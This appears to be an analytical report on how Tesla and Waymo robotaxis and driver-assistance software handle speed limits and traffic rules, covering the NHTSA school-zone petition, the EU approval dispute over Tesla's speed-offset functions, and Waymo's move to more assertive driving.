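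On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition asking it to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a file to consider the request. NHTSA's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis and records no crashes or injuries.

These are still only allegations, and the evidence for them is slight. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency counts four incidents, based on one complaint and three social media reports from the petition, so its count may rest only on the petition and those videos. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, which makes the deadline about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If it grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation,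 which could end in a recall. The petition was still pending on 19 October, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. NHTSA estimates it at 1,000 vehicles, but as of June, people who track the cars had counted only a few dozen active ones across Austin, Dallas and Houston. Lambert suspects that the agency counted the cars Tesla has certified with the Texas DMV, many of which may not be carrying passengers. Nobody can calculate a rate from the four reports without knowing how many trips the cars make past schools.

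A school zone's lower limit usually applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. A robotaxi that speeds through one may not have detected that the limit was in force, or it may have detected the limit and kept up with traffic anyway. A video taken from the roadside can't show which happened, but Tesla's logs probably could, and NHTSA could demand them in a formal investigation.

Matching the speed of other traffic, if that is what the cars were doing, is a poor excuse for speeding near a school. The limit is lower there because children misjudge traffic, and their safety matters more than saving a passenger a few seconds. Lambert, who criticises Tesla for much else, defends moderate speeding on the ground that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60, but plenty of people would want a robotaxi to keep to the limit outside a school even when other drivers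 don't.

In Texas, the company gets the ticket instead of a driver, but fines may not change how the cars drive, because a large company can absorb them as easily as Waymo absorbs parking tickets. A regulator who wants robotaxis to drive more slowly has to examine the speed the company chose.

### Waymo keeps to the limit

Waymo began offering freeway trips to a growing number of passengers in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix in mid-November 2025. According to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, Waymo said its cars would keep to posted freeway speed limits for now, though this could change as the technology develops.

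Harry Campbell, who runs a publication about driverless cars, watched the speed closely on an early trip in Los Angeles. His car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph limit. He gave the ride a B-plus and said he wished the car could go faster than the limit. Campbell is only one enthusiast, but other passengers could understandably feel the same when other cars keep passing them.

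Keeping to the limit delays the passenger very little. A ten-mile trip takes about 9 minutes 14 seconds at 65 mph and 8 minutes at 75, a difference of 74 seconds, provided that traffic is light enough to do 75. Drivers stuck behind the robotaxi also lose some time until they can pass.

Following posted limits benefits Waymo in ways that have little to do with road safety. Waymo is responsible for how its cars drive, so it can't pass a speeding ticket on to a customer. If it programmed its cars to speed and one of them hurt somebody, the injured person's lawyers could show that the company had decided in advance to break the law. A posted limit is also easy to defend in public because a legislature or highway department set it and people can complain to them about it, whereas Tesla chose the speeds for its Hurry profile itself.

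Waymo presented the rule as provisional, and it is unclear whether it still applies everywhere. The company made other parts of its driving more assertive as it expanded, so a change to this rule would not be surprising.

### Absolute speed and speed differences

The safety case for keeping to the speed limit starts with stopping distance and crash energy. The distance a car travels before its brakes engage grows in proportion to its speed, while its braking distance and the energy of an impact grow with the square of its speed.

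If the driver or software on Lambert's road takes one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry surface, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 28 metres, just short of a child who steps out at that distance. A car travelling at 78 km/h covers nearly 22 metres before it begins to brake, and it hits the child at about 70 km/h, very probably killing them. Quicker reactions would help both cars, but the faster one would still have most of its speed when it reached the child.

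The argument for matching traffic is that cars going the same speed don't have to overtake each other. If a robotaxi drives at 65 mph on a freeway where every other car is doing 75, each driver who comes up behind it must brake or change lanes. In a lane where cars follow each other two seconds apart, one reaches the robotaxi about every 15 seconds, or roughly 37 over a ten-mile trip. Any of those drivers might be looking at a phone, or pull out without checking the next lane. Tesla relies on the same idea in Europe, where it wants FSD to drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions".

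The speed difference between a robotaxi and faster traffic is a real drawback of Waymo's rule, but the rule's defenders have several answers. Traffic in the right-hand lane is already slower, so the difference there may be well below 10 mph. A driver closing in at 10 mph from 100 metres back has more than 20 seconds to notice the robotaxi. And a car that hits a barrier or a stationary lorry at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than one that hits it at 65 mph.

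The case for matching traffic is strongest on freeways, where everyone is going the same way and hardly anyone is on foot. On city streets, the people most at risk are crossing the road or cycling along it. The speed difference between a car and a pedestrian standing in the road is the car's entire speed, so every extra mile an hour adds to the danger. Waymo's policy is therefore most open to criticism on the roads where Campbell wanted to go faster. The worst reports about Tesla come from places where matching traffic is hardest to defend, such as a 50 km/h road, a 25 mph zone and the streets outside schools.

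Neither argument supports Mad Max. A car that weaves past everyone else is driving faster and also differs more from the traffic around it. The same is true of Standard if it drives at 78 when other cars are driving at 60. To justify speeding as a way of fitting in with traffic, Tesla would need to tie the car's speed to the speed of nearby cars rather than to a profile the owner picks because he is running late.

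Matching traffic also becomes circular once many cars are automated, because each car sets its speed by the vehicles around it, including other automated ones. The fleet then helps maintain the traffic speed it is supposed to follow. A fleet that keeps to the limit lowers the average speed, though it frustrates some other drivers. Sweden's transport administration made a related objection to Tesla's European plans, arguing that automated systems which "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine the law, Stockopedia reported.

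Crash records could in principle show which effect is larger, but Tesla's published figures can't. For much of 2025, the company claimed that its driver-assistance systems were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had compared only those of its own crashes in which an airbag went off with all American crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. Comparing similar crashes cut the figure to about three. That figure was still too high, because Tesla's cars are 4.1 years old on average, while the typical American vehicle is 12.8 years old and lacks newer safety equipment. People also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and they can switch it off in difficult traffic.

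Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. This is much better evidence about its driving overall, though it doesn't isolate the effect of obeying the speed limit. The most useful study would compare crashes among Teslas using different profiles on the same roads, accounting for miles driven and speed over the limit. Outside researchers can't do this because Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

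## Europe's dispute over software that exceeds the speed limit

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In the European Union, a vehicle authority has to approve a driver-assistance system before owners can use it. Tesla therefore had to tell European regulators in advance that it wanted FSD to exceed the speed limit, and explain why. National authorities have argued about the request since the spring of 2026, and Tesla has since accepted a much lower cap on speeding. The EU's member states had not voted on the system by early December.

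The European version is supervised driver assistance, like the one Tesla sells to American owners. Germany's transport ministry objected that the name Full Self-Driving was somewhat misleading, and since October 2026 Tesla has called the software Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites.

### The route to approval

UN Regulation 171 governs systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Tesla says FSD needs five exemptions from it. Four concern matters such as lane changes that the car initiates, hands-off driving, and cornering harder than the regulation allows. Exemption Request 5 would let FSD raise its maximum speed "in certain cases" to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit the car has detected.

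Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exceptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Tesla applied through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Ford had already used Article 39 to get approval for hands-free driving on motorways, according to RDW.

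The Dutch approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could choose to recognise it. To make it valid across the EU, the European Commission needs the support of a committee of national experts, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions of it lapse after six months, the Danish road authority told Reuters, whose story was published by TimesLIVE.

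The vote also affects other carmakers. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then adapt EU law to the new technology, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). That takes about two years, after which every manufacturer can use the technology. A function that lets one company's cars exceed the speed limit could therefore become a normal feature of new cars.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, during which the authority carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". This averages only 600 kilometres per car, and RDW didn't define a relevant incident. Its explanation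 also doesn't discuss the speed functions separately from the rest of the system.

In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, asked RDW to publish its evidence. It particularly wanted evidence of benefits beyond those of the automatic braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires. RDW says it cannot always share such information because manufacturers supply commercially sensitive data. Details of the software may be commercially sensitive, but that is a weaker reason for withholding crash comparisons.

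### Two ways over the limit

The dispute is about two functions. With contextual maximum speed, the software itself sets a speed above the detected limit. Traficom describes this as a way for the car to adapt to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The other function, the driver-set speed offset, originally went up to 50% above the detected limit in Europe.

Tesla's main argument for both is that the car sometimes gets the limit wrong. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, for example, it might read a 50 km/h sign that belongs to a side road. If it couldn't exceed the detected limit, it would do 50 while everyone else did 80. Driving at 80 there would be legal, even though it is 30 km/h over the detected limit.

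The company also told Traficom that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it. In that case the car has read the sign correctly, and going faster is illegal. Regulators could accept the argument about misread signs and still reject this one. But the same functions handle both cases, and the software can't always distinguish them. If surrounding cars are doing 70 when the detected limit is 50, the software may have misread the sign, or everyone may be speeding.

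Traficom notes that any car can exceed the limit, even on ordinary cruise control. The offset differs from cruise control because it is a percentage of a limit that changes along the route. A driver who sets it to 50% on a main road also allows the car to do 45 km/h in the next 30 km/h zone, perhaps without thinking about it. FSD also adapts to its surroundings, so it doesn't always drive as fast as the offset permits. But according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026), Belgian road-safety groups reported problems with how the system behaved in 30 km/h zones.

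### What Study 8 measured

Tesla supports Exemption Request 5 with an analysis called Study 8, which comes near the end of its long evidence page. It randomly selected 708 samples of driving from its European engineering fleet, not from customers' cars. Each sample had to meet these conditions:

- Contextual maximum speed, which Tesla calls "vision max speed" here, had raised the car's maximum above the detected limit.
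- The car was exceeding that limit.
- The car was on a controlled-access road, such as a motorway, or a city street.
- The car had detected at least one other vehicle, ahead or behind, going the same way.

Tesla then compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding traffic and with the speed of the fastest vehicle. It left out samples in which the Tesla's speed or the median was below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the Tesla was at or below the median. In the other 12 it was slightly above the median, but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

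Tesla's summary table gives a slightly different result, with the car at or below the fastest vehicle's speed in 99.9% of cases. A single one of the 28 slow samples that Tesla left out could account for the difference.

The result counts in Tesla's favour. A typical car exceeds its group's median speed about half the time, so a car that does so in only 2% of samples is generally following faster traffic or being overtaken. In these samples, contextual maximum speed didn't make the Tesla weave past other traffic.

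But Tesla selected only moments when the car was already over the detected limit, so the study can't show how often that happens. The published results also don't show how far over the limit the car was. On a street with a 50 km/h limit where three other cars are doing 62, 65 and 70, a Tesla doing 64 would be below the median and count as a success, though it would be 14 km/h over the limit.

Tesla also did not report whether the detected limits were correct. It concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination", but a sample could qualify whether the car had misread the limit or had read it correctly and exceeded it anyway. Checking the legal limit for each of the 708 samples would have shown how many involved real speeding. Regulators most needed this number, because it would separate the argument about misread signs from the argument about fitting in with drivers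 who speed.

The comparison with surrounding traffic is also flawed, because it requires only one other vehicle, which may be behind the Tesla. If the only other vehicle is following at a steady distance, it is going as fast as the Tesla, so the Tesla matches the median whatever its speed. Tesla doesn't say how many samples had only one other vehicle or how many of the vehicles were behind.

Measurements of traffic speed, however accurate, don't show that exceeding the limit is safe or lawful. The study has no data on crashes, near misses or stopping distances, and it leaves pedestrians out of the comparison. A driver caught doing 64 in a 50 zone normally has to pay the fine even if the car in front was doing 65.

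Tesla's other European data don't show whether exceeding the speed limit affects safety. Its engineering cars drove about 1 million miles in Europe under FSD and about 1.95 million under manual control. Tesla counted no collisions in either case, so the figures don't even show which was safer.

Study 8 also provides no evidence about the driver-set offset. Tesla selected samples in which contextual maximum speed had raised the car's limit, and software that follows other traffic is quite different from a driver who asks for 50% more speed on every road. The offset nevertheless became more contentious than contextual maximum speed.

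### Why the authorities disagreed

The Swedish Transport Administration, which manages the country's main roads, sent the committee the clearest objection. In a letter of 30 April 2026, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request, it recommended voting against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that systematic speeding would undermine the law and put at risk "the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation".

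The safety argument against letting software speed is particularly strong. People expect automated driving to be safer partly because software doesn't get impatient or copy other drivers' bad habits. Software that speeds whenever the surrounding drivers do loses some of that advantage.

Tesla could defend these functions by arguing that without them, its cars would drive very slowly whenever they misread a sign. The driver, who is supposed to be watching the road, could then press the accelerator. This is less convenient, and the driver would have to decide each time whether the sign or the software is wrong. The Swedish position is that this inconvenience is acceptable in exchange for software that doesn't speed on its own.

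The Swedish Transport Agency, not the Swedish Transport Administration, casts Sweden's vote. In June the agency told Reuters that it was still "assessing the matter". It had raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a two-hour meeting on 4 June. A spokesperson for the Transport Administration said they understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function.

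Finland was less hostile. Traficom wrote in June that it viewed the system positively overall, and that FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it noted that the offset "enables intentional speeding", and its senior specialist, Jukka Juhola, said that speeding is already very common in Finland and might be equally common with FSD. Traficom also worried that a system based on deep learning could struggle at unusually high speeds, because it might not have been trained for them. On Finnish motorways, though, the offset could not take the car above the national maximum of 120 km/h.

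Traficom was also unsure whether drivers, whose supervision is supposed to keep FSD safe, could correct the car quickly enough. A driver with hands off the wheel has to take hold of it first, while it may be turning, and keep watching the road. The faster the car is going, the further it travels in the meantime. Norway, which is outside the EU and has no vote in the committee, has also raised concerns, according to Reuters.

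Denmark and Estonia approved the system despite the speed functions. A spokesperson for the Danish road authority said drivers using FSD are fully responsible, including for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official said speeding remained a concern, but Estonia approved FSD because the driver has ultimate responsibility. Estonia hadn't decided how to vote at EU level. Belgium relied more on testing. Its authorities had access to all the Dutch test data and ran a shorter test phase of their own, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026).

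The argument that the driver is responsible is stronger for the offset than for contextual maximum speed. A driver who sets an offset of 20% has chosen to go faster and can fairly be held responsible. When the software raises the maximum because other cars are going faster, the driver is responsible for a decision they didn't make and may not have seen. They have to notice the change, work out whether the detected limit is correct, and slow the car down if it is.

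The driver's responsibility does not settle, in either case, whether regulators should approve a function that could foreseeably be used for speeding. Traficom considered foreseeable use when it asked how Finnish drivers would behave, and this seems the better approach for an authority that has to decide before the cars are on the road.

### From 50% to 10%

Two member states raised concerns about the speed offset at the committee's meeting on 5 May, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). On 6 October, the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a deal in which Tesla would limit the offset to 10%. In return, he promised to argue for rapid approval across the EU.

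On 3 November, RDW announced that it had "assessed and approved changes" to the system. According to the statement, which Tesla Mag quotes in French, drivers could previously set a margin of up to 50% and can now set at most 10%. RDW describes the margin as a departure from the speed limit for when safety and the flow of traffic require it. The setting also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Tesla will deliver the changes through a software update to cars with its newer hardware.

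The table shows the effect of the change on roads with limits of 50 and 100 km/h when the car has detected the limit correctly. The stopping distances again assume a one-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed limit | Offset | Highest speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0% | 50 km/h | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h | 32 m |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 75 km/h | 52 m |
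| 100 km/h | 0% | 100 km/h | 83 m |
| 100 km/h | 10% | 110 km/h | 97 m |
| 100 km/h | 50% | 150 km/h | 166 m |

The old maximum roughly doubled the stopping distance on both roads. The new one is much safer but still adds some risk. If a child steps out 28 metres ahead, just far enough for a car at 50 km/h to stop, a car doing 55 km/h hits them at about 27 km/h, and a car doing 75 km/h hits them at about 66 km/h.

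In return, driving 10% over the limit saves 33 seconds on a stretch that takes six minutes at the limit, which is 5 kilometres on the slower road or 10 on the faster one. Like the old American offset, the 10% offset allows the same percentage over the limit beside a playground as on an empty main road.

The lower cap is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's argument about misread signs. If the car detects a limit of 50 on a road where the limit is 80, a 10% offset lets it do only 55, while the old offset would have let it do 75. A margin of 10% makes more sense as a tolerance for traffic that runs slightly over the limit, which is what the Swedish letter opposed. The cap also doesn't protect anyone if the car reads the limit as too high. A Tesla that detects 100 on a road with a limit of 50 could still do 110.

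RDW called the changes minor and said the approval remained valid on the same terms. It added that other speed-related functions are now off by default, but did not say which. If contextual maximum speed is one of them, drivers will have to turn on the function that Exemption Request 5 was meant to permit. This would answer part of the objection about responsibility, because the driver would have chosen to let the software decide.

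Later in November, RDW approved further changes. Drivers must now scroll a control upwards to confirm a maximum speed above the one the system displays, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red when the car exceeds the limit, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Drivers are therefore less likely to speed without noticing, but people outside the car are safer only if the warning persuades the driver to slow down.

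### The vote in December 2026

By 19 November, eleven countries had recognised the Dutch approval, including Italy and, despite its earlier concerns, Finland. The committee had discussed the request in June and October without voting. It was due to consider the request again on 1 December, but the Commission moved the meeting to 15 December. Grassi reported on 2 December, in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*, that nothing had been decided.

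The agenda for 15 December gives the subject half an hour and adds the words "with possible vote". The committee could therefore still put off its decision. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) worked out how the numbers might add up:

| Countries in favour | Number of states | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and the 11 that recognised its approval | 12 | 28.6% |
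| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed to pass | 15 | 65% |

These totals are only a guide, because a country that recognised the approval at home can still vote against it in the committee. France matters most among the countries that haven't declared support. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands and has concerns about speeding and drivers' attention. Without France, the countries in favour would need to win over states with another 17.9% of the EU's population, which is almost half the combined population of the remaining 13 countries.

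Sweden asked Tesla to remove the speeding function, and a 10% offset doesn't meet that condition. Sweden's population is too small for it to block the request alone. The committee's discussions are confidential, so the public doesn't know how many other governments agree with Sweden.

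## Waymo's shift to more assertive driving

Waymo used regular software updates to make its robotaxis drive more assertively, whereas Tesla had to tell European regulators in advance that it wanted its cars to exceed the speed limit. People in San Francisco found out about Waymo's changes by sharing the road with its cars. Before 2025, they had mostly complained that the cars waited too much.

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report of 2 December, describes Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024 but until recently wouldn't take one downtown. Her car once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. In The Journal's *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), a podcast about the same reporting, Bindley recalled Waymos that waited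 behind stopped Ubers and delivery trucks and paused longer than seemed necessary at stop signs.

On NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymos also gave way at four-way stops, always letting the other driver go first when both cars arrived together. Under the usual rule, the car on the right goes first, but she noted that in practice the bolder driver often does. A car that always gives way can repeatedly lose its turn at a busy junction, holding up the cars behind it.

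Waymo's cautious cars could still be hard to predict. A reporter who took five Waymo rides in June 2023 for Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* found that drivers and pedestrians kept well clear and seemed unsure whether the car would slow for a crosswalk or how it would handle a four-way stop. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already described contacts, some of them simulated, in which the Waymo slowed and stopped just beforehand in a way that a cyclist or pedestrian may not have expected.

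Waymo's stated tests of good driving gave little weight to delays for people stuck behind its cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three main capabilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a driver and following the applicable driving rules. A robotaxi can do well on all three even if it holds up traffic for ten minutes behind a furniture van before completing its trip.

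### What people saw change in 2025

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, noticed the change early and took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride-along to show it around mid-2025, before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin. According to SFist, a local news site, the car started rolling at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes the car as creeping forward before the person had crossed. The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes the distance between the car and the pedestrian, which matters most for judging the risk.

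Riggs said he was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" from the cars in general. He had been documenting their behaviour, so he was better able than most people to notice a change, but a ride-along can show that a behaviour exists without establishing how common it is.

Bindley collected more examples that autumn. In September, Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a San Francisco tunnel when both changed lanes at once, which she had never seen anyone do there. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when the Waymo in front of him began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front end. At a multilane four-way stop in the Pacific Heights neighbourhood, a Waymo set off at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Jeffries now uses Waymos downtown and thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes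 pass other cars more closely than she expects.

Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, includes running red lights in his summary of the Journal's findings, but Bindley doesn't allege this in her report. She does mention a Waymo that killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. A Los Angeles Times columnist writes that the cat had wandered under the vehicle, which suggests a problem with detecting animals more than an impatient driving style.

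Waymo has confirmed the overall policy but only some of the specific behaviours:

| Behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive driving in general | Riggs, passengers, other drivers | Confirmed as deliberate |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo | Confirmed as deliberate |
| Going first more readily at four-way stops | Bindley | Fits the policy, but not confirmed separately |
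| Moving off while a pedestrian is still on the crosswalk | Riggs, Schreiber | Defends assertive driving in general |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley | No comment on specific incidents |
| Rolling through a stop sign | A resident, repeating a friend's account | Says it designs its cars to stop fully |
| Making an illegal U-turn | Two police officers | Said it was looking into the incident |

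The evidence that Waymos make rolling stops is particularly thin. Cossette Drossler told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at a junction without stopping. Waymo's reply concerns the design, so it doesn't rule out that one car failed to stop. But if the reply is accurate, Waymo has kept the rule requiring full stops, which Tesla programmed its cars to break in 2020 and most human drivers also break. Drossler, who makes rolling stops herself when she considers it safe, didn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stopped fully on an empty street, but she also didn't entirely trust the car to judge when the street was empty enough.

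### Why Waymo says it made the change

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco" because the city gets so busy. He added that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo regularly updates their software to prevent this.

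The case for assertive driving gets stronger as the fleet grows. One robotaxi that waits behind every delivery truck delays the few drivers behind it, but several hundred on the same streets could slow traffic across the neighbourhood. Human drivers are also used to going round stopped trucks, so they may not expect the car ahead to wait.

Waymo also has a commercial reason to want quicker cars. A robotaxi stuck behind a truck earns less, and passengers like Jeffries may avoid using it for trips to busy areas. Aman Nalavade, a Waymo product manager, told Tech Brew in 2023 that San Francisco was a very lucrative ride-hailing market. Other drivers largely share Waymo's interest in getting its cars past a blockage, but at a crosswalk, assertive driving can save the company and its passenger a few seconds with no benefit to the pedestrian.

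David Margines, another product director at Waymo, argued to the Chronicle that an assertive driver is safer because it is more predictable, doing what people expect other humans on the road to do. He said the company's data showed that the more human behaviours had made its cars safer, though SFist noted that it hadn't seen the data.

His argument draws on research the company had been doing into what people expect of drivers. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) sets out a framework called Drivership, and four of its seven authors worked at Waymo. Waymo (2025) says the framework grounds good driving in "the mutual expectations we have of one another on the roadway". One of its principles is that automated cars shouldn't surprise other people. A Waymo researcher told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that her team had found a way to measure surprise.

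However, people on the same street can expect different things. Schreiber was "taken off guard" when the Waymo accelerated behind him, but a driver waiting behind that Waymo might have been surprised if it had stayed still. Drivers also expect each other to roll through stop signs, which Waymo says its cars don't do. The company must therefore have decided to disregard some expectations, but it hasn't published a list of which ones.

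### The double yellow line as a ranking of rules

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane, where the rule against crossing a double yellow line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. A human would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

One way to program this is to rank the rules by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving developer nuTonomy used on its cars. Each possible course of action gets a score for how badly it would violate each rule. In the simplest version, the software compares two actions on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. Developers can also leave some rules unranked against each other.

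Waymo hasn't said whether it uses a ranking, and weights or a trained network could produce the same manoeuvre. But a ranking fits Ludwick's explanation well, and it shows what the explanation leaves out. Here is how it might handle the truck, with invented scores where lower is better:

| Priority | Rule | Wait | Cross and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't endanger anyone | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Don't obstruct traffic | 120 seconds | 5 seconds |
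| 3 | Don't cross a double yellow line | 0 metres | 25 metres |

Waiting behind the truck and passing it are equally dangerous, so the software applies the second rule, on obstruction. Passing causes less obstruction, so the software chooses it without checking the third rule, on crossing the yellow line. If the developer swaps the second and third rules, the car waits until the truck moves, much as Jeffries' car waited behind the furniture.

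If the car followed this ranking literally, it would pull out round a truck that had paused for two seconds, because any amount of obstruction outweighs any distance on the wrong side of the road. It might also drive past a queue at a red light. The developer therefore has to set a minimum delay before obstruction counts and a maximum distance that the car may travel on the wrong side. The software must also distinguish a parked truck from one waiting in traffic.

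The zeros in the first row depend on another decision, about how much extra risk is small enough to ignore. Crossing into the oncoming lane nearly always adds a little risk. If the software measured that risk precisely enough, waiting would win on the first rule every time and the car would never pass, so the behaviour Ludwick describes requires somebody to set a threshold. That threshold may affect more people than the order of the rules does, and an outsider who sees only the ranking won't know it exists.

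Ludwick's reason for crossing, the rule against obstructing traffic, applies only if someone is waiting behind the robotaxi. If the street behind is empty, crossing may still be sensible, but the car is then breaking a traffic rule to save its customer time, and the developer should have to defend that separately.

A robotaxi should wait for a gap that lets it pass the truck without affecting oncoming drivers, because making them brake only moves the obstruction to the other lane. It also needs somewhere to go if the truck pulls away or a pedestrian steps out while it is passing. Some rules should apply even when the road is blocked. For example, a robotaxi shouldn't pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, because the law is meant to prevent exactly that.

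Waymo could publish these limits without revealing its code. An opinion article, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), proposes that manufacturers identify the risky situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary street conditions or other people's safety. Manufacturers would then demonstrate what the car does in each situation and what happens when its confidence drops. So far, Waymo has told the public only that its cars cross double yellow lines, but it could also state how long they wait, how far they may cross and how much of the oncoming lane they must be able to see.

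Ludwick also said that Waymo designs its software "to respect the rules of the road". Bindley said on NPR that, according to the company, it doesn't intentionally make the cars bend rules. That is consistent with Ludwick's example only if obeying the more important of two conflicting rules counts as respecting both. Many careful drivers would agree that it does, but legislators didn't rank the two rules, so Waymo's engineers had to.

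### The San Bruno U-turn

The best-documented violation from this period is a poor example of the policy. On the night of 26 to 27 September 2025, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. He told Bindley that they had just been discussing how Waymos were starting to drive more like humans when one across the junction made a U-turn. They saw a sign prohibiting the turn and pulled the car over.

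Police who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them couldn't write a ticket. California has since partly filled that gap with notices of noncompliance. The department joked on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and police reported the turn to the company as a "glitch", according to The Business Journal (2025). Waymo said that it designs its system to follow the rules of the road and that it was looking into the situation, as Sweeney (2025) reported in *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'*.

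The U-turn soon became a standard example of the new assertiveness. But Ludwick's justification for crossing a yellow line depends on a second rule that conflicts with the first, and none of the accounts of the U-turn mentions such a rule. No truck was blocking the road, and no passenger was in a hurry, since ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) reports that the car was empty.

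The software may have missed the sign, or Waymo's map may have lacked the restriction. Waymo may also have made its cars turn around more often in general, which could make an existing gap in the map more likely to cause an illegal turn. Waymo could probably tell from its logs which happened, but it hasn't published an explanation. Until it does, the incident is good evidence that a Waymo car broke the law, but not that the company intended it to.

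### Yielding at crosswalks

Some Waymos were already failing to yield to pedestrians before the 2025 reports of a new driving style. On 30 December 2024, the Washington Post published a test by its technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco on a road with a 35 mph limit. In his description, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, he would step onto the painted stripes, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see if it stopped. Often it drove straight past, even when he was standing on a small median halfway across.

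*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) also reports that Fowler filmed more than a dozen failures to stop in a week. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025) says the cars stopped for him only about 30% of the time, although California law required them to stop. Waymo replied that its cars consider various factors before stopping. A forum post by rivoluzioneurbanamobilita claims that the company admitted to following "social norms" rather than laws, but this hostile paraphrase may overstate what Waymo said.

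Fowler tested only one crossing, and he knew what he was looking for. A fair comparison would also need the share of human drivers who stopped for him there, which may well have been low. Still, the test shows that the cars were less consistently polite than their reputation suggested, since they gave way to other cars at four-way stops but drove past a man on a crosswalk.

A misunderstanding could explain some of the failures. Fowler stepped out and waited for the car to show that it would stop, and the software may have taken his waiting to mean that he didn't intend to cross. A car doing 35 mph needs about 40 metres to brake gently to a standstill, so the software has to decide early whether to stop. A human driver and a pedestrian can settle this with a glance or a wave, but a pedestrian can't make eye contact with a Waymo. When the software can't reliably predict whether someone will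 cross, the developer has to choose between the risk of stopping unnecessarily, which delays the car by a few seconds, and the risk of driving past someone who is trying to cross and leaving them standing in the road.

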